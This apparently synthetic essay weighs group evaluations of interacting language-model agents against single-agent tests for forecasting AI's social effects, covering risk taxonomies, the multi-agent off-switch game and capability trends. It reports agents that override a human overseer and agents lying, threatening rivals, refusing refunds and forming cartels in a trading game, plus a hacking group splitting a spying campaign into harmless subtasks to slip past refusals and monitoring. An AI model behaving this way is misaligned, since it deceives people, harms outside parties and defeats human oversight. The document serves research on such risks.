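# Evaluating groups of interacting language-model agents as a basis for planning for a world full of AI agents

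## Groups of AI agents and what it means to evaluate them

An AI agent is a language model equipped with software that gives it tools, memory and a goal, so that it can act over many steps instead of answering a single question. Two or more agents whose actions affect one another make up a multi-agent system. Evaluating such a system means measuring how well the agents perform as a group, what their work costs, and how they treat each other and the people outside the group. The field is young, and evaluators still mostly test one agent at a time, for which their methods are much better than those for testing groups.

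Researchers disagree about whether forecasts of AI's effects on society need group tests. Some argue that nobody can say much about a world full of agents before measuring agents in groups. Others think that scores for single agents already provide most of the information a forecast needs. Another objection is that laws, management and the pace of adoption shape the outcome more than anything a test can measure.

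### From language model to agent

A language model on its own takes a text prompt, produces a continuation and stops, and it keeps no memory of the exchange. It becomes an agent through its scaffold, the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, prompts and turn order. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write this in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* as agentic LLM = LLM + harness, where "harness" is their word for the scaffold.

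The scaffold runs in a loop. It writes the goal and the recent history into a prompt, and the model responds with an action, such as a command to run a program or open a web page. The scaffold carries out the command, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. The loop repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the budget runs out. In many systems, memory is just notes that the scaffold stores and later pastes into a prompt.

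Model and scaffold are easy to separate. Hermes Agent, a personal-assistant program, runs with many different language models, connects to around 20 messaging services and builds up its own written instructions for recurring jobs, according to *Hermes vs. OpenClaw, Cybersecurity Alarms Ring, More-Interactive Conversations*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter issue. A test score therefore applies to a particular pairing of model and scaffold, and changing either can change the score. The word "agent" has no settled definition. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) leaves the choice among definitions open. It uses "autonomy" only for automation without a human in the loop and does not imply that the system has a will of its own.

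### How agents interact, and for whom

The simplest way for one agent to affect another is to send it a message, which becomes part of the other's prompt. An agent can delegate by starting another agent, giving it a goal and perhaps a budget, and getting back a report, often without any record of how the helper reached its result. Agents can also interact without exchanging messages, as when two agents edit the same files or two shopping agents try to buy the last seat on a flight. Each then detects the other only through changes in their shared environment. Evaluators can easily miss these interactions because there is no conversation to read.

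Ownership matters as much as the channel. A team is a multi-agent system that one owner runs for one purpose, such as a web shop with separate agents for customer mail, stock and refunds. A population is a multi-agent system whose agents serve different owners or goals. For example, a hundred flat-hunters might each have an agent writing to the same few landlords' agents. The shop's owner can rewrite every prompt and switch off every agent, but nobody has that power over all the flat-hunters' agents, and those agents have no particular reason to help each other.

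Groups also differ in how authority is divided. In a hierarchy, one agent directs the rest. For example, a coding assistant's lead agent splits up a request, gives the tests to one helper and the documentation to another, and merges their work. In a group of equals, such as several agents marking up the same draft contract, no agent has final authority. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, demonstrated a larger group of equals in April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes nine agents that worked in parallel on an AI safety problem, ran their own experiments and shared findings through a common forum.

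Someone designed that forum and told the nine agents what to work on. *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts designed interaction, where a designer assigns roles and enforces turns, with spontaneous interaction, where no agent has to read or answer anything. Its example of spontaneous interaction is MoltBook, a social media platform for AI agents, where each agent cycles through browsing, posting and responding, and no human scripts the exchanges.

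Research on multi-agent systems is decades older than language models. Li and colleagues trace it to Smith's Contract Net Protocol of 1980, a method for computers to divide tasks among themselves. In 1999 Wolpert and Tumer formalised the problem of choosing rewards for individual learning agents so that the whole group does well, which is still open in many settings. Rubenstein and colleagues showed in 2014 that a swarm of a thousand robots could assemble itself by following local rules. In 2023 Park and colleagues used language models to simulate a town of 25 agents and observed social behaviour that arose from their interaction. That simulation is now dated, since it ran on models from 2023 or earlier, and in 2024 Project Sid had hundreds of agents interacting over longer periods.

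Current numbers are far larger. Li and colleagues put MoltBook at over two million agents in April 2026. In September Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes a snapshot of its own operations. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI* both report that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. This figure counts agents running at the same time, not how many of them exchanged messages or worked on the same files, which is more interesting for group evaluation. Ordinary firms are some way behind. In *The state of AI in 2026*, by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), 40% of respondents from large organisations said they were scaling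 up agents. In a Deloitte survey covered by Inc. Russia, only about 15% of 501 leaders reported large-scale, coordinated use of several agents.

### How a test of one agent works

An evaluator writes a task with a checkable result, fixes the scaffold and the budget, and starts the agent in a fresh copy of the environment. When the agent stops, a program or a human grader scores the result. CORE-Bench is a simple example. It gives a model the code and data behind a published paper, and the model has to rerun everything and confirm that it can replicate the findings (Anthropic, *When AI builds itself*).

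A run is one complete execution of an experiment. A single run is weak evidence of an agent's success rate, because a language model's output is partly random and the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Evaluators therefore repeat the test. If the agent passes k out of n runs, its estimated success rate is k/n, with a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the true rate. If the true rate is 50%, the standard error is about 16 percentage points with ten runs and 5 with a hundred.

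A pass rate means little unless one knows how hard the tasks are. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, compares models with PhD-level experts at writing chemistry and biology protocols. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take people. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how METR combined three sets of tasks, from single steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds up to research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR hired programmers and timed them. One task, which asks for custom graphics-processor code to speed up a program that tests trading strategies, took them about eight hours, according to Understanding AI. METR can then express a model's ability as a length of task, measured in hours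 of human work rather than the time the model needs. Anthropic reports that METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was "at least" 16 hours, near the upper end of what METR's tasks can measure.

### What changes with a group

The design above works because the evaluator can hold everything except the agent still. With a group, the thing that earns the score is no longer the agent. Li and colleagues offer a minimal definition. Let fᵢ be the result that agent i reaches alone, and let g be the result of the whole group under a given interaction structure, meaning the arrangement of who can read and answer whom. The group shows collective intelligence when

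g(f₁, …, fₙ, interaction structure) > max(f₁, …, fₙ),

that is, when it beats its best member. They add the condition that no predefined hierarchy or protocol produces the gain. Adding agents does not guarantee this, and neither does improving each one. Agents that never read each other's output amount to n separate agents, however good they are.

The inequality is useful, but it leaves out cost, and a group of ten usually costs more to run than its best member alone. It also assumes a shared scale, which is fine for a team solving a maths problem. A population of buyers and sellers has no common score, so the evaluator has to pick one, such as the total gains from trade, the result for the worst-off owner, or the harm to people who never sent an agent. Two evaluators could reasonably disagree about whether the same run went well.

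There are also far more possible groups than models. Ten models working alone need ten evaluations, but they can form 2,002 different teams of five if models can repeat, and 100,000 if it also matters which model takes which of five roles. Scaffolds, prompts and turn orders multiply this further. Nobody will test more than a small fraction of these combinations, so any general claim about groups depends on the untested ones resembling the tested ones.

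An agent's own results also depend on the other agents it interacts with. A negotiating agent that does well against patient sellers might concede far too much to an aggressive one, and its score against patient sellers would then mislead anyone who deployed it against aggressive ones. Because agents in the same run react to each other, a run with 25 agents does not provide 25 independent observations, and for many questions about the group it provides only one.

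That makes the price of a run a serious problem. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's nine agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used roughly $18,000 of computing. They closed 97% of the performance gap that the task set, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week, a striking result from a single project. Twenty repetitions at the same price would cost $360,000 and still be a small sample.

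A live population is even harder to evaluate because nobody can reset it, and long public trials such as AI Village have much the same problem. Li and colleagues worked around this on MoltBook with "probing agents", which looked like ordinary members, posted tasks with known answers and stayed out of the discussion that followed. The method yields many measurements from one society, but it cannot show how a second society with the same members would have turned out.

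### Capability, propensity and the questions planners ask

Capability is what a system can do when it tries, while propensity is what it tends to do when it has a choice. Evaluators who know that an agent can delete a company's records still don't know how often it does so while doing some other job. To measure capability, they look for the best scaffold, allow a generous budget and take even a rare success seriously. Propensity is a rate, so measuring it takes many runs in situations where the agent has more than one course open to it, and the rate may shift with the wording of the task.

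Records of actual use combine the two with other factors. Ftrain reposted a passage in which Anthropic compares METR's test with Claude Code, its coding tool. METR's test had found a model capable of tasks that would take a human nearly five hours, yet 99.9% of turns in Claude Code lasted less than about 42 minutes. Part of the gap arises because METR measures how long a task would take a human, while Anthropic measures how long the model runs. But Anthropic also notes that METR's setting has no human interaction or real-world consequences, whereas in practice users interrupt and Claude pauses to ask for feedback. The longest turns later became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suspects that a doubling of the user base and a shift from hobby projects to more tightly defined work contributed. If so, measured autonomy fell even though the model had not become less capable.

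Anthropic's internal monitoring comes closer to measuring propensity. Mint reports that a monitor checks each action of the company's agents before execution, and that in August 2026 it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000 in total. However, the rate depends on where Anthropic set the monitor's threshold, and it excludes actions the monitor missed.

The measurement a planner needs depends on the question. For jobs, the planner mostly needs to measure capability at a given price, such as whether a team of agents can do all the work of an insurance claims department, including hand-overs, for less than the salaries cost. For markets, propensity matters more. If most buyers and sellers use agents, a forecaster wants to know what prices those agents settle on when nobody has told them whether to compete. Security requires measuring both, because a group's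 inclination to break into a network matters little unless it is able to do so.

The most direct evidence concerns the pace of AI research, and it comes mainly from inside one company. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that capability benchmarks may not reflect how far automation has gone in practice. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* likewise judges existing benchmarks insufficient for forecasting where automated research is heading. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, an 11-week METR investigation found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they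 would be without AI.

Those two numbers measure different things, and the second rests on informal polls and interviews. Still, the gap between them is a reason not to multiply one person's speed-up by the head count and treat the result as a laboratory's pace. Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

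In EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), 41% of the organisations already let agents make or approve material business decisions. Suppose a benefits office has one agent draft its decisions and another check them. Its managers need to know how often the checker catches the drafter's mistakes, and testing either agent alone does not measure that directly.

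## The case for testing groups of agents before forecasting their effects

The benefits office with its drafter and checker is a small case of the general argument for group tests. Many of the people who make it are linked to the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems. Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. AI agents will interact with each other widely.
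2. What a group of agents does cannot be worked out from how its members score alone.
3. AI's effects on society are things that groups of agents bring about.
4. So anyone who forecasts those effects needs measurements of groups.

Few people dispute that agents will interact. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect this for three reasons: adoption is growing, agents that act and adapt on their own will outcompete systems that wait for a human, and more agents in use means more encounters between them. In February 2025, though, they called groups of advanced agents relatively rare. Eighteen months later, Anthropic's red team wrote in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) that an increase in real-world interactions between agents was imminent, and that these could plausibly come to outnumber interactions that involve a person.

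Only some social effects of AI agents are group outcomes. Prices and the results of cyberattacks are, because they depend on what agents do to each other. But if ten million people each use an agent to fill in a tax return, accountants may lose work even though the agents never interact.

The case depends mostly on the premise that group outcomes don't follow from members' individual scores. If they did, a planner could multiply one agent's score by the number of agents and skip the expensive group tests. The underlying question, which researchers call composition, is whether a property of every member, such as honesty, is also a property of the group. Hammond and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that a group of safe agents is itself safe. Agents that serve their owners faithfully can still come into conflict if the owners' interests diverge. Errors that are tolerable in one agent can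 compound in a network. Agents can also have abilities together that none of them has alone.

Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real case that came to light in November 2025. A hacking group known as GTG-1002 had Claude split a spying campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, then gave those subtasks to other Claude agents. No agent refused, presumably because none saw anything harmful in its task, and Anthropic's monitoring failed for much the same reason.

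### Three kinds of failure and seven causes

Hammond and colleagues sort group failures by the agents' goals and by whether the agents are meant to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal choose incompatible actions. To demonstrate this, the researchers trained one GPT-3.5 model on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. The pair failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

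Conflict covers any case in which agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for the rest. War and overfishing both fit this definition. Hammond and colleagues cite a benchmark called GovSim, in which Piatti and colleagues gave 15 language models a shared fishery, a shared pasture and a pollution problem to manage. Even the best models sustained the resource in only 54% of cases.

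Collusion is cooperation at the expense of someone outside the group. The report gives the example of the German petrol market, where many stations began using price-setting algorithms in 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28% in places with two competing stations. The report treats this as strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to collude, though they were much simpler than today's agents.

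The classification is useful to forecasters because the three failures should change differently as models improve. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. They do not expect the same of conflict or collusion, which stem from the agents' goals and which greater ability may make worse.

The report then lists seven risk factors, meaning mechanisms that can produce any of these failures.

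| Risk factor | How it causes trouble | Example in Hammond and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others don't, and gain by hiding or distorting them | A trading agent trained for profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark |
| Network effects | Small changes in the agents or their connections alter the whole network | GPT-3.5 rewrote 100 news articles repeatedly; by the eighth rewrite, correct answers to questions about them had fallen from about 96% to under 60% |
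| Selection pressures | Training and users' choices favour agents with bad habits | Cooperation failed to evolve among language-model agents |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to each other set off feedback loops | The "Flash Crash" of 2010 in financial markets |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or make threats they cannot take back | The Soviet "Dead Hand" system for automatic nuclear retaliation |
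| Emergent agency | A collection of harmless systems acquires goals or abilities that no member has | No case study; the authors call the subject quite speculative |
| Multi-agent security | Large numbers of agents open new routes of attack | One doctored image can pass hostile instructions through a network of up to a million agents |

The report is a catalogue of what can happen. Only three of its 13 case studies are historical events, and none of those involved a language model. It also leaves out any risk that a single system could produce in essentially the same way, and almost all the benefits of groups. Those limits are reasonable for a taxonomy, but they mean it can't be used to estimate what share of AI's harms will come from interaction, or whether the gains will outweigh the harms.

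Hammond and colleagues think that getting the missing numbers will require new kinds of evaluation. They want developers to test how well a model cooperates, how easily other agents exploit it, and whether dangerous abilities appear only when agents act together, such as getting round safeguards. They also recommend open-ended simulations of larger populations, and studies of how closely tests and simulations match real deployments. The whole argument depends on these studies, because measuring groups that behave unlike real ones does little to help a forecaster.

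Hammond and colleagues acknowledge several obstacles to testing groups of agents. Researchers have not yet worked out in detail which chains of events the tests should look for. Agents from rival companies will interact once deployed, so their developers would have to test them together, which commercial secrecy discourages. Hammond and colleagues suggest that governments could broker such tests through AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Since a large population of the best agents would cost too much to simulate, they also propose using smaller models trained to imitate the larger ones within a narrow domain. Someone would then have to check that the smaller models behave like the originals.

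### How one score can hide very different risks

A single-agent score is not enough to predict how much a group's errors will vary, even when the agents never exchange a message. Suppose 1,000 agents each handle one case a day, and each errs with probability 1%. The expected number of errors is 10 a day whether or not the agents tend to err together, but how far the daily count strays from 10 depends on whether they do.

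Let N be the number of agents, p the probability that any one of them errs, and r the correlation between the errors of any two. Each agent contributes p(1−p) to the variance of the total. Each of the N(N−1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of r·p(1−p). The sum is

variance = Np(1−p)[1 + (N−1)r].

| Correlation r | Mean errors per day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10.4 |
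| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.5 |

With independent agents, a day with more than 20 errors happens about once every two years. At a correlation of r = 1, all the agents do the same thing, so no agent errs on 99 days in 100 and all 1,000 err on the remaining day. At r = 0.1, the number of errors each day depends on their exact pattern, which the correlation alone doesn't determine. In one standard model, each day has its own error rate, drawn from a beta distribution, and the agents then err independently at that rate. No agent errs on about two days in three, but more than 100 err on about one day in forty. An office with enough staff to correct 30 mistakes a day could keep up in the independent case but would regularly be overwhelmed in this one. Testing a single agent wouldn't reveal the difference, because its error rate is 1% in every case.

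Because the correlation is multiplied by N−1, a correlation too weak to notice between two agents matters a great deal among a thousand. There are good reasons to expect some correlation. Hammond and colleagues point out that few companies can afford to build leading models, so many agents will run on the same few models, and that even different models share much of their training data.

The average score hides r, but single-agent tests can still reveal part of it. If an evaluator gives one agent the same 1,000 cases several times and it fails on the same 10 every time, then copies of that agent will fail together whenever they face one of those cases. Anderson distinguishes misbehaviour that reaches many agents through something in their shared environment, such as a web page or a company's common code base, from misbehaviour that passes from agent to agent. Testers can check for the first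 kind by exposing a single agent to a suspect web page, provided they know which page to suspect, but they need a group to observe the second. It is unclear how serious the second kind is. Anderson cites Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), who found the risks easy to mitigate at present, though he suspects that this may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate realistic spread.

### Agents that accept correction in a group that does not

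The most precise case of failed composition comes from game theory and concerns corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) builds on a single-agent model that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017.

The agent can act at once, wait for a human to approve the action, or switch itself off. Acting is worth u to both the human and the agent, and switching off is worth 0. The agent is unsure of u. The human knows u but makes mistakes, and approves the action with probability e^(u/β)/(e^(u/β) + 1), where a larger β means more mistakes. Waiting helps because the human will usually veto a harmful action, but the human will also sometimes veto a good one. The agent is corrigible if it expects waiting to be worth at least as much as either alternative.

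If the agent's belief about u is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this holds exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/2β. The agent therefore defers to the human unless it is confident enough that u is positive or that it is negative.

The authors then give a firm two agents, each in charge of one advertising campaign, and a single marketing manager who oversees both. If both campaigns run, they share a budget 40/60 and the result is worth 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent believes in its own campaign (μ = 0.48) and expects the other's to lose money (μ = −0.48). With σ and β both set to 1, the limit for corrigibility is 0.5, so each agent is just inside it. The agents choose at the same time, and these are the payoffs they expect, with agent 1's given first:

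| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

When the other agent is off, each agent prefers waiting (0.49) to acting (0.48), so each passes a corrigibility test when tested alone. If both are on and plan to wait, agent 1 can do slightly better by acting (0.41 against 0.39), because waiting would let the manager run only campaign 2, which agent 1 expects to fail. Once agent 1 acts, agent 2 also prefers to act (0.10 against 0.03), and agent 1 still prefers acting to waiting (−0.10 against −0.18). Both agents therefore override the manager, although each expects a worse result than if both had waited. This is the game's only pure Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of definite choices from which neither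 agent can gain by changing only its own choice.

In one case, agents that are corrigible alone also form a corrigible group, however many there are. This happens when the values of their actions simply add up, as in u₁ + u₂ for two agents, because the other agent's contribution then appears on both sides of every comparison and cancels out. But a small interaction between the actions can break this result. If there is a bonus of 0.15 when both actions go ahead, an agent with μ = 0.4, which is corrigible on its own, stops waiting when it expects the other to act, because it behaves as if its mean were 0.55, which is over the limit.

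There are reasons to be cautious about planning from this result. The margins in the advertising example are thin, a hundredth or two in places, and the agents begin close to the limit. Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure with many other ways of combining two values and call it the norm, but they leave most of those results to an extended version of the paper. Their agents also answer to one human and cannot communicate, and each knows the other's beliefs, which are fixed. Agrawal and colleagues say that communication or taking turns could make things better or worse.

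The definition is also strict, because a group counts as incorrigible if it has even one equilibrium in which some agent would rather not wait. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagined two nations whose cyber-defence agents detect the same threat. Both agents waiting is an equilibrium worth 6 to each side, and both acting is another, worth 3. The group counts as incorrigible because of the second equilibrium, even though the first is better for both sides. A group test could show which equilibrium real agents would settle into, which the mathematics can't. The paper involves no language models, so its result proves that composition can fail but doesn't indicate how often it does.

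### How few group tests developers publish

Hammond and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that, to the best of their knowledge, security testing of leading models covered only individual systems. On 26 August 2026, Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, found two examples of multi-agent evaluation in system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests and risks. One is some basic testing of what agents can do together, in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5. The other is Vending Bench Arena, in which agents compete to make money.

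Anderson mentions this count in passing and doesn't list the cards behind it, so it is best treated as a well-informed observer's impression at that date. Any card published since August could change it. The count also covers only what developers publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* documents 30 agents and finds that most of their developers share little about safety, evaluations or effects on society. Some developers may well run group tests without publishing them, but those tests are of almost no use to forecasters outside the company.

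Even so, Vending Bench Arena has already revealed behaviour that a solo test could not have. According to Anderson, Claude lied to others in the game, threatened rivals, refused refunds and formed illegal cartels. A solo test could reveal lying if the agent had someone to lie to, but forming a cartel requires at least two sellers.

Some of the work happens outside the laboratories. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* follows the AI Village, which began with four agents. The agents share a goal and a group chat, and each has its own computer and memory files. AI Digest, the research initiative that launched the Village, wants to base society's response to AI on what these systems can do, now and in future. It runs the Village mainly so that policymakers, journalists and anyone else can watch agents at work, which is why its team chose one continuous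 public run over a series of repeated experiments.

Most of this case comes from a fairly small group of people. The Cooperative AI Foundation published the 2025 report and Anderson's article, and Hammond, who is affiliated with the foundation, co-wrote the off-switch paper. The report also has dozens of contributors from other universities and companies, and anyone can check the mathematics. However, the count showing that system cards include few tests of agent groups comes from an organisation that wants more of these tests.

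### When the members do predict the group

Critics can use much of this evidence to argue that testing groups is unnecessary. The driving models failed together because one pulled right and the other left, and an evaluator could have learned that by asking each of them separately. The mean number of errors among 1,000 agents follows directly from the error rate of one. Corrigible agents form a corrigible group whenever values are additive. Even where they don't, Agrawal and colleagues worked out what the group would do from a description of its members: what each agent believed, how erratic the human was and how the two campaigns combined. On this view, the failures show that a single average score is too crude, and better tests of single agents, plus some theory, might be enough.

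Anderson grants that a test of one agent might in theory draw out the same worrying behaviour that appears in a group, but he denies that it can show how a larger swarm would develop or what it could do. His main example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, some of which cited their peers' actions as a reason to carry on. Agrawal and colleagues would add that additive values are a special case, and that small departures from them are enough to make the result fail.

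Predicting the advertising agents' behaviour required knowing exactly what each expected from the other and how it would respond. Another answer to the critics is that, in practice, nobody knows this about real language-model agents, and the obvious way to find out how an agent responds to others is to test it with them. Forecasters also don't know in advance which outcomes they can safely calculate from single scores.

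This supports a weaker premise than the one on the list, namely that some group outcomes don't follow from members' scores, and that finding out which ones often takes a group test. It also suggests that evaluators needn't test every possible group. After one pairing of the driving models failed, an evaluator could screen every later model alone by asking which way it pulls over for an ambulance.

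## The case for forecasting from single-agent tests

Many forecasters use single-agent tests for much more than screening one model for a known failure. They assume that if they know how capable one agent is and how fast that capability is growing, they can work out most of what matters about a world full of agents. Few people defend this assumption as a doctrine, but forecasters rely on it in practice when they take the best data series available, extend it a few years, and reason from there to jobs, research and security. METR did something similar when it assessed Anthropic. The 1.9-fold acceleration that The Indian Express reported came from an index of how the company's models score when tested individually.

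The strongest version of this view requires only that a group and its best member improve together, even if they perform at different levels. If good teams always beat their best member by about the same margin, a forecaster who ignores teams will correctly predict how fast group performance grows but misjudge its level, and a few group tests would be enough to correct that error.

### How forecasters use time horizons

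*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a 2025 paper from METR, introduced the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR gives an agent six runs at each task, checks suspicious successes for cheating, and fits a logistic curve to the results. Since METR assumes that difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time, the curve can be written as

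p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b),

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs, H is the 50% horizon and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the 80% horizon, H·4^(−1/b). With b = 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour.

To extrapolate, a forecaster picks a doubling time d and assumes that a current horizon of H will grow to H·2^(m/d) after m months. METR's 2025 paper found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, while Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months. METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Starting from 16 hours, two years of growth would produce a horizon of about 170 hours (roughly a month of full-time work) at the slower rate and about 1,000 hours (half a year) at the faster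 one.

The starting point is uncertain too. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Once a model passes most of the longest tasks, the task length at which its estimated success rate falls to 50% lies beyond nearly all the data, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

That shape may be wrong even for shorter tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily outside this range. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore requires much less improvement than raising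 it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold gains and would take equally long at a constant doubling time.

METR has since added tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the update on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that require judgment. For example, METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

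### How forecasters use the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, takes a different approach. Its Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. The underlying idea comes from the statistics of school exams, where a pupil counts as able if they do well on hard papers, and a paper counts as hard if able pupils do badly on it. In a model of this kind, the expected score of an AI system on a benchmark is

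1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates all these quantities together. It can therefore compare two models that never took the same benchmark, as long as other models link the benchmarks they did take.

On this scale, GPT-5 scores 150. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. The best score has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since September 2024. Using its own version of the index, OpenAI calculates a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). At those rates, the best score would rise from 166 to 180 or 182 in a year.

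A forecaster then has to interpret the ECI score of 180. Epoch AI publishes curves that convert an ECI score into expected scores on particular benchmarks, but no such curve exists for wages or prices. The ranking of models also changes with the subject. Astra leads in mathematics, while Fable 5.1 leads in software engineering by 167 to 164.

Some forecasters work around METR's 16-hour limit by inferring a model's time horizon from its ECI score. If horizons double three times a year while ECI scores rise 14 points a year, each doubling corresponds to about 4.7 points. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5's score, 159.3 to 165.8, would then correspond to a 2.6-fold range of horizons, approximately, even if this relationship holds.

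There is also some evidence that both measures overstate what the models can do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that horizons on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That is well below what a 16-hour horizon would suggest, though OpenAI's staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved.

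### Better models against better arrangements

Many ways of combining models become unnecessary when a better model is released. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) gives an example from coding tools. In 2024, many of these tools had a large model describe a change to a program and a small model rewrite the file, because large models were bad at formatting edits. The small model often misread the description. By June 2025, a single model more often did both jobs in one step. Yan co-founded Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin.

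Cognition's experience also suggests that a good helper can't fully make up for a weak lead. In October 2025 it let SWE-1.5, a fast and cheap model, consult the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 on tasks that seemed difficult. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) reports that this closed only a small part of the performance gap, because SWE-1.5 was poor at choosing when to consult Sonnet and what to ask, so the weaker model limited quality. Yan also reports that pairing Claude with GPT, both leading models, worked well on the hardest problems, but gives no figures.

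The ECI gives a rough comparison between running more copies of a model and waiting for a better one. OpenAI's o3-pro runs several instances on the same task, according to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025). It scores 147.5, while plain o3 scores 147.1. GPT-5 reached 150 two months later. The Pro version of GPT-5.5 scores three points higher than the plain one. If it also runs several instances, the extra copies raise its score by less than three months of progress would at the current trend.

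A good arrangement can still matter when a better model arrives, because its owner can usually put the new model into it. Epoch AI also cites Anthropic's research system, in which several copies of Claude beat a single copy of Claude Opus 4 by 90.2% on an internal test while using 3.75 times as many tokens. That result doesn't show whether such gains would remain at equal cost.

### Coordination failures as ordinary errors

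If groups of agents fail because each agent misunderstands instructions or believes what it is told too easily, better models should fix the problem without anyone studying groups. Yan's 2025 essay, the best-known engineering argument for single agents, includes a version of this claim. The essay is now dated, but it is still useful because Yan has since written about what changed.

Yan's example was a copy of the game Flappy Bird. A lead agent assigns the background to one helper and the bird to another. The first builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., the second builds a bird that moves wrongly, and the lead has to combine them. Sending both helpers the original request doesn't solve this, since each still makes small decisions about style that the other can't see. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), a write-up of a session with Yan, likens the loss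 of information to a game of telephone. Yan recommended having one agent do the whole task in sequence, and expected that better communication between agents would "come for free" as single agents got better at communicating with people.

By April 2026 Yan had partly changed his mind. Models had become much better at summarising their work for collaborators, and Cognition was running several kinds of multi-agent system. In one, a second copy of Devin reviews the first one's code and finds an average of two bugs per submission, about 58% of them severe. The review works best when the reviewer starts without the coder's context, which doesn't fit well with the earlier advice to share everything. In another, a manager agent divides a large project among helpers. Yan still wants only one agent at a time to make changes, and he calls unstructured swarms "mostly a distraction".

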